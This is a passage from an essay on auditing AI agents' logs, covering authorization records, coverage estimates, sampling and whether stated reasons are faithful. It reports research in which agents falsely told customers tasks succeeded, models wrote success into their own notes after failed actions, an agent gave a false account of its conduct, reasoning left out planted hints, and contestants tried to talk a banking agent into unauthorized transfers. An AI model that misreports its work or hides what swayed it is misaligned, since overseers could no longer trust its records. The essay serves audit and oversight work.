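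Designers disagree about the last row. The log in *Faramesh* (2026) holds only decisions and deliberately leaves out outcomes, so an auditor would need a second log to learn whether the directory disabled the account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* keeps one record for each decision, and the components that carry out the decision add the outcome to that record. A single record seems more useful to an investigator, who would otherwise have to match entries between logs.

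They also differ on when to save the record. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the checker writes the entry before it forwards the action, and rejects the action if the write fails. Uchibeke's software signs the decision before returning it but saves the log entry afterwards. This keeps about 9 milliseconds out of a median delay of 53, but a crash before the entry is saved could leave an action with no saved record.

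### Rules that a record can't decide

An authorization record is useful to an auditor only if it has the fields that the rules require. Nian and colleagues measure this with the structural policy decidability rate:

```
structural policy decidability rate =
    rules that the record is sufficient to decide
    ÷ all rules
```

A rule is "structural" if a machine can check it. Suppose a company has four such rules, and its log records the time, agent, action, account and result for everything its agent does. The auditor also has a list of which accounts belong to executives and which run software.

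| Rule | Fields needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may lock at most 50 accounts an hour | Action, time | Complied |
| The agent may not lock accounts that run software | Action, account | Complied |
| The agent must notify the help desk within ten minutes of a lock | Action, time | Broke the rule |
| The agent may lock an executive's account only after human approval | Action, account, time, approval | Undecidable |

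The rate is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The log shows that the agent locked the finance director's account at 02:40 on Tuesday, but it has no field for approvals, so the auditor can't tell whether anybody approved the lock.

Logging more events wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues prove this by pooling every field that the record preserves about the relevant steps:

```
π is decidable only if F(π) ⊆ F̂(s₁) ∪ F̂(s₂) ∪ … ∪ F̂(sₖ)
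```

Here π is the rule, F(π) is the set of fields needed to decide it, and F̂(s) is the set of fields that the record preserves about step s. For the executive rule, F(π) includes the approval. If no entry has an approval field, the pool doesn't have one either, so the rule remains undecidable no matter how many entries in the same format are added.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the log held an approval for a different executive's lock, the pool would contain the field, but the auditor still couldn't decide whether the agent complied on Tuesday. The condition is also slightly too strict if read literally. If the agent had locked no executive's account all week, the auditor wouldn't need to see any approvals to know that it had kept the rule.

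The company can't repair the log afterwards if the approval left no record. It could ask the manager on call whether she approved the lock, but would then be relying on her memory. Before the agent acted, the company needed to decide which fields the rule required.

An agent can break the rules and still have a high decidability rate. The help desk rule counts towards the 0.75 even though the agent broke it, and an agent that provably broke all four rules would score 1. The company could also reach 1 by dropping the executive rule from its list, and under the paper's conventions, a company with no rules scores 1 too. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the list of rules, and an average can hide the most important rule.

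### Refusals and unused permissions

A log of actions has no entry for an action that was refused. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes that the component granting permission should sign a record of every decision, including refusals. This August document is an individual Internet-Draft, like Sharif's log format.

Suppose the agent asks to lock the finance director's account 40 times in one night, and the checker refuses each time because nobody has approved it. A log of completed actions would show none of these requests. The company would want to know about them, because they could mean that an attacker is steering the agent, or that a thief has the director's password and nobody was awake to approve the lock. B argues that people need records of refusals more often than any other kind, yet keep them least often.

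A permission can also go unused. If a manager approves the lock at 02:55 but the agent has crashed, the thief can keep reading the director's mail until morning. A record of the approval with no lock after it would direct an investigator to the crashed agent instead of the approval process. B also calls for a record when a request starts waiting for approval, because an unanswered request would otherwise leave no trace. That record still wouldn't show whether the manager is considering the request or asleep.

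Matching records don't show which event came first. If the agent locked the account at 02:40 and a manager approved the lock at 09:00, both records could name the same account and rule. Comparing their times helps only if the auditor trusts both clocks. B's solution is to generate an unpredictable code at approval and have the directory refuse to disable the account without it. If the directory's record includes the code, the approval must have come first. The code should work only once, or a single approval could cover 50 locks, and it should expire, or the agent could use an approval from March in August. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for payments, in which the component that signs a transaction must first receive a signed approval.

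The draft requires each record to disclose what its signature covers, what establishes the order of events, whether the component that wrote it could also block the action, and how it calculated any deadline. The power to block matters most for refusals, because if the checker only gives advice, a record marked "denied" doesn't show that the agent obeyed. The draft also doesn't cover agents that act without asking, so even a complete set of decision records may leave out some actions.

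### A ledger with proofs

Checking requests one at a time can miss violations of a rule about totals. Uchibeke acknowledges that a series of permitted transfers could add up to a forbidden amount. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. A $45,000 purchase by one and a $60,000 purchase by the other would each fit the budget, but together they would exceed it by $5,000.

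In Sterling's design, no agent can change shared data directly. Each agent can read only the part it needs and proposes changes to a "meta-agent" that can read everything. The meta-agent follows a fixed checklist, not a language model's judgment. It computes what the data would be after the change and tests the rules on the result. If they all hold, it makes the change and adds a ledger entry with the new data and proof that the rules hold. Otherwise, it refuses the change or refers it to a person, and the ledger entry records the rule that failed. Every decision adds exactly one entry, and nobody can edit or remove entries.

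Sterling uses a formal model of how programs run to prove two main results about this design. First, if the data satisfies the rules at the start, it will satisfy them after every change the meta-agent makes, whatever the agents propose. Second, the ledger will contain every decision. The proofs hold even if an agent invents facts or follows an attacker's instructions, because agents can only make proposals. They don't rule out bugs in the software that implements the design, so Sterling recommends adding a separate monitoring layer.

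One application is billing for drug tests under Arizona's public health programme. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days. Suppose one such patient has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quicker test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm it. But the relapse has reduced his allowance to one detailed test every seven days, so the programme won't pay. An agent that has only the billing history would approve the claim. The meta-agent also has the new result, so it can refuse the claim, and an auditor can find out which rule the claim would have broken.

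A person can override the rules but has to record the decision in the same format, so an auditor can find overrides as easily as refusals. The proofs that cover human decisions assume that all other activity stops until the person decides, so that the facts don't change in the meantime. That assumption is reasonable for a clinic waiting for a doctor, but less so for a company under attack, because the attacker won't stop while the agent waits for a manager.

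### Proving that the announced rule was applied

The idea of proving that a decision followed a rule is older than language-model agents. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) wanted authorities to show that they had applied an announced set of rules consistently in every case. They called this "procedural regularity". Publishing the rules is not enough, because a person singled out for a tax audit can still wonder whether the authority followed them or an official's whim. Publication can also defeat the rules' purpose by showing tax cheats what to avoid.

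Their solution uses cryptographic commitments, in which the authority publishes a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document, but the authority can't later substitute a different document without detection. The authority commits separately to the rule, the facts of the case and the outcome. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed outcome, without seeing any of the three. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the authority to reveal what it committed to.

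Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US lottery that grants 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. The department's software drew random numbers in a way nobody could repeat, so even inspecting all the code couldn't confirm the winners. Under their proposal, the department would commit to its software and the applications in advance, and start the draw from a random number it couldn't control. Anyone with access to the committed material could then rerun the draw and get the same winners.

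A company could use the same method to prove that it applied clause 4 to the employee's account without revealing the clause's criteria to thieves. But the employee would learn only that the company followed its rule, not which facts to dispute.

The method also requires that the same rule and facts always give the same outcome. A language model may choose differently when run twice, so the method is a poor way to prove why an agent chose to lock an account. It works much better for the policy check, because anyone with the rule and the facts can repeat it.

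### Objections

A permitted action can still be a bad one. Kroll and colleagues concede that following a rule consistently doesn't make the rule good policy, and Sterling's meta-agent would enforce a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. Defenders of authorization records can reply that the records help to locate the fault. If the lock broke clause 4, something is wrong with the agent or the checker. If the lock complied with the clause and was still a mistake, somebody should rewrite the clause. This is a good reply, but the employee would still need the agent's reason to learn why it chose a lock over a password reset.

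The checker may also depend on the agent for its facts. Uchibeke's sample refund policy requires each request to include a reason code from an approved list. An agent that enters the code for "damaged item" will meet this requirement even if the item is fine. The signed authorization record then repeats the agent's own account. A company can reduce this problem by having the checker get facts from their source, such as the sign-in service, though it must still trust the machine that runs the checker. *CATP* acknowledges that its signed receipts can't prove that this machine behaved honestly.

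When permissions are broad, recording the rule that permitted an action can provide almost no information. Uchibeke, who founded the company that sells the checker, reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, the policy allowed almost any transfer. The checker allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it (99%), so an auditor would find a valid permission for nearly every transfer that a contestant had tricked the agent into requesting.

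At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded. But the policy at that level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so it would have blocked honest customers too. The contest is good evidence that a checker can keep enforcing its rules after somebody has fooled the model, but much weaker evidence about policies that a bank could use, because the paper compares only the two extremes.

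Authorization records can at least show that permissions are too broad. If 98 of every 100 records cite a rule that the agent "may do anything an administrator can", an auditor knows which rule to narrow. However, narrower rules send more requests to people, and a manager who receives 200 requests a night may start approving them without reading them.

Some rules depend on meaning, and checkers can't yet apply them mechanically. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. A checker can search a message for names and account numbers, but "the only dentist in the village" might identify someone just as well. They leave open which such rules a machine could check from a record, and what resources that would take.

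A company can replace such a rule with one that a machine can check. Clause 4 does this for "convincing evidence of theft", but an employee who uses the remote-access service and sets up a forwarding rule may satisfy clause 4 without stealing anything. The company could instead send these cases to a person and record her judgment, but this is slower. It could also ask a second language model to judge them, but the authorization record would then depend on a model's opinion, which people who focus on permissions wanted to avoid.

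## Can a reported percentage be trusted? Checking for missing actions and weak records

A company that reports 94% coverage has to know how many actions its agent took, and it can't learn that from the agent's log. In the 1,000-action example, the log contains 940 actions. Anyone who has only the log will divide by 940 and get 100% coverage, however many actions are missing, and a documented-justification rate of 66% instead of 62%. If the agent had taken 2,000 actions and logged the same 940, the company would still report 66%, but the true rate would be 31%.

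PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US body that oversees company auditors, says that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a firm made but never recorded, the auditor might start from the shipping documents. For an agent, the equivalent of those documents is a record of its effects that its own software did not write.

A denominator can also omit known actions. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) had an agent in a simulated bank propose changes, then asked the same language model in a separate request to approve or stop each one. The agent proposed 916 changes. The system rejected 259 of the approval requests as too long before they reached the model, and one got no answer. Of the 656 answers the model returned, 644 (98.2%) were valid decisions, but these covered only 70.3% of the proposed changes. Both percentages are correct,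 but a reader who saw only the 98.2% would think that almost every change had been judged.

### Matching the log against another record

Staff directories, payment services and cloud providers often keep their own logs of the changes they make. An auditor can list every change made under the agent's credentials and look for a matching entry in the agent's log, with the same account, the same type of change and nearly the same time. Suppose the cloud provider's log has 900 entries for the agent, and 846 of them match:

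| Where the action appears | Actions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 846 | The agent acted and recorded it |
| Provider's log only | 54 | The agent acted through a route that its logging software does not monitor |
| Agent's log only | 94 | The provider's log missed the action, or the action never took effect |

The auditor now knows of up to 994 actions, so coverage can't be higher than 940 ÷ 994, or about 95%. The list of 54 unlogged actions is more useful than the percentage because somebody can find out how each one went unlogged.

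This check requires the agent to have its own credentials. If it shares an administrator's account, nobody can tell from the provider's log which of the two made a change. The check can also miss actions that change nothing, such as searching 500 sign-in histories, because they appear in the provider's log only if the provider records reads as well as changes.

Khatchadourian tested how well different checks detect a missing entry. Two small models each worked through eight arithmetic cases three times, for 48 runs. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from copies of the record, but did not change a second record made by the software that carried out the calls.

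| Check | Damaged records detected |
|---|---|
| Do repeated runs of the same case agree? | 0 of 48 |
| Is the record in the right format? | 0 of 48 |
| Are the required tools listed? | 24 of 48 |
| Does the record match the second record? | 48 of 48 |

The results were the same for both kinds of deletion, and the last check raised no false alarms on intact records. The check for required tools failed on half the runs because the tools were optional in those runs. Repeated runs agreed perfectly even with every call deleted, because the same calls were missing from all of them.

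A perfect score was almost guaranteed because Khatchadourian damaged only one of the two records. Both records came from the same running program, so an action the program never registered would be missing from both. The company's cloud provider is a better source for the second record than another part of the agent's software.

Matching can also expose actions the agent recorded that never took effect. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what agents claimed with what had changed in the database, using 9,876 runs of simulated customer service. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. For example, an agent would tell a customer that it had processed a refund when the database contained no refund. The figure was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, but one such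 setting isn't enough to show that checking caused the difference.

These percentages also need a stated denominator, which is failed runs. Across all three kinds of task, the false claims came to 616, or about 6% of all runs. An auditor who saw only the agents' messages could not have identified those 616.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Some actions may be missing from both logs. A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many actions an agent took. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population when they can't count every animal. They mark some animals, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

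The agent's log contains 846 of the 900 actions in the provider's log, or 94%. If it also contains 94% of all actions, then 940 is 94% of the total:

```
estimated total = 940 × 900 ÷ 846 = 1,000
```

Since 994 actions appear in at least one log, about six are missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses official and church records to estimate unreported deaths. It calculates the missing number directly, by multiplying the number of deaths found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then dividing by the number found in both. For the agent's actions, this gives 94 × 54 ÷ 846, which is also 6.

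The estimate assumes that the two logs are independent, meaning that an action's presence in one does not change its chance of being in the other. A network outage that stops both logs breaks this assumption, making the estimated total too low and coverage look too high. Suppose one lasted an hour, during which the agent took another 100 actions. The counts of 940, 900 and 846 would not change, so the estimate would still be 1,000, but the true total would be 1,100 and coverage would be 85%, not 94%.

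Sources in health research often depend on each other in this way. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a doctor who examines someone killed at work probably knows whether the police and labour inspectors have been notified, and is more likely to report the death as work-related if they have. The same deaths therefore tend to appear in several Norwegian registers, and deaths missing from one are often missing from the others. The article adds that researchers can't directly test whether two sources are independent.

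*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking for dependence between two requires a third. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* reports estimates of 958, 814 and 766 breast cancer cases from the three possible pairs of its three sources. The 958 was too high because cases in one source of that pair were less likely than usual to be in the other. After merging those two sources, the researchers got an estimate of 803. A company could compare its agent's log with both the cloud provider's log and the staff directory's. If the pairs gave totals as different as these, it shouldn't publish any of them as the denominator.

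The calculation also assumes that every entry is real and that the auditor has matched the logs correctly. If 40 of the 94 actions found only in the agent's log never happened, the estimate falls to 957. If the auditor misses 46 matches because the two systems' clocks are out of sync, it rises to 1,058. Even a good estimate gives only the number of missing actions, so the company still wouldn't know whether the six were password resets or deletions of customer data.

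### Checking a random sample

Once a company has a reasonable count of actions, someone has to read the recorded reasons. Reading all of them is rarely practical, but a fairly small random sample can be enough. If 59 randomly chosen records all pass review, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its records would pass.

The number 59 comes from calculating how likely such a result would be if the company were wrong. If only 95% of records were good, the chance that all 59 would pass is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. With 58 records, the chance is 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cutoff. In a 2005 guide to testing materials for nuclear fuel, Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the general formula, which also covers samples with some failures. Allowing one failure raises the required sample from 59 to 93.

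The PCAOB's standard uses nearly the same numbers. Under it, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may accept a sample of 60 with no failures, but may find the risk too high if there are two or more failures. According to the standard, population size has almost no effect on the sample size needed unless the population is very small, so a sample of 59 is about as informative for 940,000 records as for 940.

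Most samples will contain failures. If 69 of 100 records pass, the best estimate is 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 77%. A company that scored 69% in March and 74% in June therefore has little evidence of improvement. The interval applies only to logged actions. If the log contains 94% of all actions, and the missing ones count as having no documented justification, the rate for all actions would be between about 56% and 73%.

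A reviewer may be unable to check some records in the sample, for instance because another system has deleted the sign-in history that a reason refers to. Under PCAOB's standard, auditors should ordinarily count such items as failures. This rule is important for agents because their evidence may not last long. Dropping ten uncheckable records from the sample of 100, instead of counting them as failures, would raise the result from 69% to 77%.

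A random sample is also a poor way to check rare actions. If 20 of the 1,000 actions deleted customer data, a sample of 59 would contain about one of them. Under the standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling, so a reviewer should read the reasons for all 20 deletions and sample the other actions.

### Two reviewers and a written standard

A pass rate depends on who reviews the records. Two reviewers could read "sign-in from Singapore at 03:09" and disagree about whether it explains an account lock. A company can reduce this problem by writing down its standard, with examples, and having two people independently apply it to the same records.

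Suppose both reviewers pass 61 of 100 records and both fail 25. The first reviewer alone passes another eight, and the second alone passes another six. They agree on 86 records, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.86 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56)
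      = 0.68
```

The correction matters when most records pass. Two reviewers who each passed 95% of records at random would agree about 90% of the time, but their kappa would be close to zero.

The 14 disagreements are worth discussing because they usually show where the standard is unclear. High agreement doesn't prove the reviewers are right, though. If neither knows that the company's remote-access service can make an employee appear to be in Singapore, both will accept reasons that depend on the sign-in's location.

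### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read every record instead of a sample and would cost much less than two people, but the evidence so far is discouraging, at least for models that read only what the agent wrote.

Advani asked five models to tell false claims of success from real ones in the customer-service runs. The score was the chance that a model would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The models rated runs that ended with confident phrases such as "successfully updated" as more complete, whether or not they were.

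A much simpler program that learned from the frequency of words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for a person to check, the simple program caught 72% of the false successes, and the best language model caught 13%. But half of the runs the simple program flagged were false alarms, and it worked less well when moved from airline to retail tasks. The five language models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Still, any reviewer who can't look in the database has to guess whether a refund exists.

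Khatchadourian's September 2026 tests are closer to reviewing a reason, because the models had to decide whether the evidence supported an action under a written rule. The 108 cases included actions the rule permitted, actions it forbade, and actions for which some evidence was missing. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a general language model, and Jev, a model that chooses quickly from a fixed list of answers, each judged every case three times.

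| Result | DeepSeek | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with its own repeated answers | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Approvals when evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Cases it got wrong all three times | 9 | 46 |

Jev was more consistent but much less accurate, so a company that compared the reviewers only by running each one twice would have picked the worse one. Some of Jev's mistakes did no harm in this setting, because it blocked actions it should have sent for review. Approving an action when evidence is missing is more serious, because the review is meant to find unsupported actions.

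Khatchadourian also varied whether the reviewer could see the agent's rationale. In one case, the agent proposed granting an expired referral offer. Jev approved it in 18 of 20 attempts with the rationale and in only one of 20 without it, while DeepSeek blocked it every time. This was a single case chosen for study, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, but the result suggests that an agent's explanation can make some reviewers less likely to notice a bad action.

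Using two copies of the same model does not solve the problem, because mistakes and omissions shared by both don't lower the agreement score, as Li, Li and Cheng (2026) point out in *Canonical Procedural Actions*. They had two separate runs of a model label the actions in 32 customer-service records, and the labels overlapped by 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the runs also had to cite the same surrounding evidence for each label, the overlap fell to 0.798. When the researchers replaced all 24 labels with a single one, which removed all the information from the labels, the overlap rose to 0.986.

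A language model could still be useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether the sign-in named in a record took place. Before using one to judge whether a reason is adequate, a company should compare its judgments with those of human reviewers on a sample of records, and publish how often they agreed and which kinds of record they disagreed on.

### Planting test actions

A company can also plant actions itself and check whether they appear in the log. This avoids the denominator problem because the company knows how many actions it planted. If 57 of 60 appear, estimated coverage is 95%, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 98%. The test can also find gaps that matching the logs would miss, such as searches that change nothing and actions missing from both logs.

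The result applies only to the routes that the company tests. Locking sixty accounts through the agent's usual software would not test the unmonitored command line, so the company should plant some actions there too. It also needs dummy accounts so that nobody is locked out. The people who maintain the log shouldn't know when the test will happen, because they might fix the logging just for that week.

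The same idea works for testing reviewers. Suppose a company slips 20 bad records into the reviewers' pile, such as one citing a sign-in that never happened, and the reviewers pass five. If they pass a quarter of all bad records and never fail a good one, a result of 69 passes in 100 means only about 59 records were good. In its standard, the PCAOB warns about this kind of error, which remains even if an auditor examines every item.

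### Defaults and deleted evidence in a research log

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs to test whether agents behaved the same way when they repeated a case. The cases were all synthetic and involved suspicious transactions and errors in financial data. The study's logs had several defects that checking for blank fields would not have revealed.

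Each run was supposed to end with a decision, such as "dismiss", "escalate" or "investigate". If the software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer, it filled in the last option on the list. For a suspicious transaction this was "investigate", which is also a sensible decision. The log didn't record which decisions the software had filled in, so nobody can now tell them apart from the agent's own.

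The software also rewrote the logs of cases in which the agent's decision had changed between runs, and left the lists of tool results empty. Investigators would most want to see the evidence in these cases, and they could easily take an empty list to mean that the tools had returned nothing. Leaving out the damaged records would have biased the results, because the loss was concentrated in the inconsistent cases, so Khatchadourian dropped the analysis of evidence instead.

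Even the recorded settings were unreliable. The logs gave a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random, for Claude requests that specified no temperature. One model never used a tool in any of its 400 runs and therefore scored 100% for repeating the same sequence of tools, so Khatchadourian reported it separately.

Khatchadourian deserves credit for publishing these defects, and the later *DFAH-Bench* rejects unreadable answers instead of filling them in. A company could easily have the same problems without knowing. If its software writes "policy requirement" whenever an agent gives no reason, every reason field will be full. Reviewers might notice the repeated phrase, but would be much less likely to notice a default that looked like a specific reason.

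### *Claim Laundering*

A false record can also cause another mistake, because agents often read their own records to decide what to do next. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when the record reports a success but the environment shows a failure. For instance, an agent's notes might say it turned on Wi-Fi when the phone's screen shows Wi-Fi is off.

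They studied models that choose an agent's next step from a fixed list. They collected 1,235 moments at which an agent had to decide whether a step was finished, and wrote five versions of each, for a total of 6,175:

| Version | Record lists the action | Record claims success | Environment shows success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | Yes |
| Done, with claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not attempted | No | No | No |
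| Failed | Yes | No | No |
| Failed, with claim | Yes | Yes | No |

Everything else stayed the same, so comparing two versions shows how much one change affects the decision. For example, comparing "done" with "failed" isolates the effect of what the model can see in the environment.

The researchers tested four models on phone apps, household tasks described in text, and online shopping. In all 12 combinations, some part of the record affected the decision more than the environment did. For one model working on phones, listing the action in the record roughly tripled the probability that it would declare the task complete. Showing it a screen on which the action had worked raised that probability by only about 5%. When an action had failed but the record claimed success, the models went ahead anyway in most cases:

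| Setting | Decision | How often the models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Declare the task complete | 84–96% |
| Household tasks | Move on to the next step | 80–97% |
| Online shopping | Buy the product | 53–100% |

The researchers had written those false claims themselves, so they also checked whether a language model would produce such claims. They gave a model descriptions of a phone's screen before and after an action that had no effect, and told it to summarize the step critically. In 78 of 200 cases (39%), it still wrote that the action had succeeded. When three decision models read these false summaries, they declared the task complete 77% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 48% when the summary was accurate.

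This is strong evidence that a false record can mislead these models, because the paired versions rule out most other explanations. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which an action had failed. They also studied small, fast decision models, and a larger model that reasons before acting might check the screen more carefully.

The models often had the information needed to detect failed steps. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it detected these steps much better than the models' own answers did. They used it to stop agents from moving on after a step that had probably failed. In household tasks where 30% of actions failed silently, this raised the success rate from 42.5% to 61.2%. Stopping the agent at random about as often gave 58.2%, so most of the gain came from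 making it try again. In online shopping, the classifier raised the success rate from 8.5% to 13.5%, while random stops lowered it. The classifier also had to be trained on the same agent's runs, since a version trained on the artificial pairs cut success in shopping to 2.5%.

The 39% is the most important result for anyone measuring records. If the agent's model fills in the field for whether an action worked, a complete log may contain many successes that never happened. The outcome of an account lock should come from the staff directory, which records whether the account is disabled.

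### Narrowing the scope

A company can raise its score without improving any records by changing which actions count. Suppose 300 of the agent's 1,000 actions are refund refusals, and only 30 have a checkable reason. If the company decides that refusals are out of scope, its documented-justification rate rises from 62% to 84% (590 ÷ 700). It could also exclude anything done through the command line, arguing that engineers monitor it separately, which might remove most of the unlogged actions from the count.

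A company may have good reasons to narrow the scope, such as storage costs or employees' privacy. Readers can judge those reasons only if the company publishes the list of actions in scope, the date of each change to it and a rough count of the actions left out. When the list changes, the company should recalculate the previous figure under the new list, so that a change in scope doesn't look like progress.

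The percentage also depends on what counts as one action. If an agent runs a script that disables 50 accounts, the company could count one action with one reason or 50 actions that share a reason. Under Li and colleagues' labelling scheme, several lookups count as one action when they serve a single purpose, and a single message can contain two actions. Either approach can be sensible, but percentages based on different definitions aren't comparable. For disabled accounts, counting each account seems better, because each of the 50 employees may want to know why she was locked out.

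### Combining measures into one index

The Agentic Log Retention Index, which its creator proposes in a HackerNoon article, gives the whole record a single score. It adds weighted points for how long logs are kept, whether they include every step, and whether they are protected against tampering. In the article's example, an agent gets 0.30 for keeping logs for 90 days, 0.35 for logging every step and 0.25 for signatures. The total is 0.90, and anything above 0.85 is supposed to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

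None of the three parts is specifically about reasons. Under the framework behind the index, each log should include the agent's reasoning, so a strict assessor might deduct points for leaving it out. If reasoning counted for a quarter of the 0.35, an agent that recorded none would score 0.81 and fail. But an assessor who took "every step" to mean every action would give the same log 0.90 and pass it. Nobody could tell from the total which interpretation the assessor had used.

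The other parts of the score can hide problems too. The article's sample code stores the input, output and time, but has no separate field for a reason. Its "signature" is an unchained hash made without a key, so anyone who edits an entry can recompute the hash and hide the change. The 90-day retention period is about half the six months that the EU's AI Act sets as the usual minimum for high-risk systems once those duties apply. An agent with all three problems could still score 0.90.

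## Are the recorded reasons the ones that produced the action?

Every fact in the decision record for the 03:12 lock could be accurate even if the agent really acted on an attacker's email. Measures of coverage and checkability can't detect this, because they compare the record with the world, not with what produced the action.

### Who writes the reason, and when

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on the text before it. If the model writes "the sign-ins are too far apart for one traveller" and then issues the command to lock the account, that sentence was part of its input when it chose the command. The sentence could therefore have affected the choice, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites research in which a model's answer could sometimes be read from its internal activity before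 it had written any reasoning. In those cases, the reasoning may only justify a choice the model had already made.

A reason that the company requests after the lock can't have affected it. The model has only the log to work from, so it writes a reason that would explain such a lock. That reason may well be right, since the same model will often weigh the same evidence the same way. But OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had given a false account of its own conduct.

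A company can also have a second model infer the reason for an action from the log. This is useful for summarizing thousands of old runs, but the company should label each result in the record as the second model's inference.

Some records avoid the problem because they describe a calculation that ordinary software performed. Temel's robot copies its rationale from its planner's comparison of options, and an authorization record comes from a fixed checker. Chang and Chang's rule requires a record to exist before any lasting change is made, but this establishes only that the record came first, since a language model still fills in much of it.

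Agents vary widely in how often they have written down a reason by the time they act. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored the logs of agents doing technical research, such as training small language models. GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its ideas no later than the first experiment that tested them, compared with 12% for Kimi K3 and 2% for Claude Opus 5. The lowest figures may reflect gaps in the logs more than the agents' behavior, because some logs leave out the model's reasoning.

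### Planting a hint

One way to test a stated reason is to plant a cause and see whether the reason mentions it. The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those cases have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

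Only the hint differs between the two questions, so it probably caused the switch. To test a security agent the same way, a company could take cases in which the agent does not lock an account, add an email asking for a lock, and read the reasons it records for any locks that follow.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used planted cues to show that models' explanations often left out things that had swayed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended their test to 12 publicly downloadable models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

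These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. Young used two methods on the same cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program counted reasoning as acknowledgment if it contained a phrase that pointed to the hint, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the program and panel |
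|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the second method and could fail the first. A company that reports a faithfulness rate therefore has to publish its judge's instructions too. The early figures are also a poor baseline for measuring progress. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

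The most important result for decision records is that these models acknowledged the hint much more often in their long reasoning passages than in the shorter answers they then wrote for the user. A keyword search found the acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked only for a choice of answer and a short text has less room to mention anything. Under either explanation, a company that stores only the agent's short reason would lose the acknowledgment.

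The test can also count switches that the hint did not cause. A model that is unsure among four options may pick the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions and counting only the ones the model answered correctly without the hint.

Even a perfect score would cover only the influence that the researchers planted. An agent might mention the email and leave out something else that mattered more. The test also works only on models that hints can sway, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that this weakness disappears as models improve. Young's 12 models still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of attempts on average.

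### Altering the written reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning but not the question. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that reasoning. The effect of these changes varied greatly from task to task.

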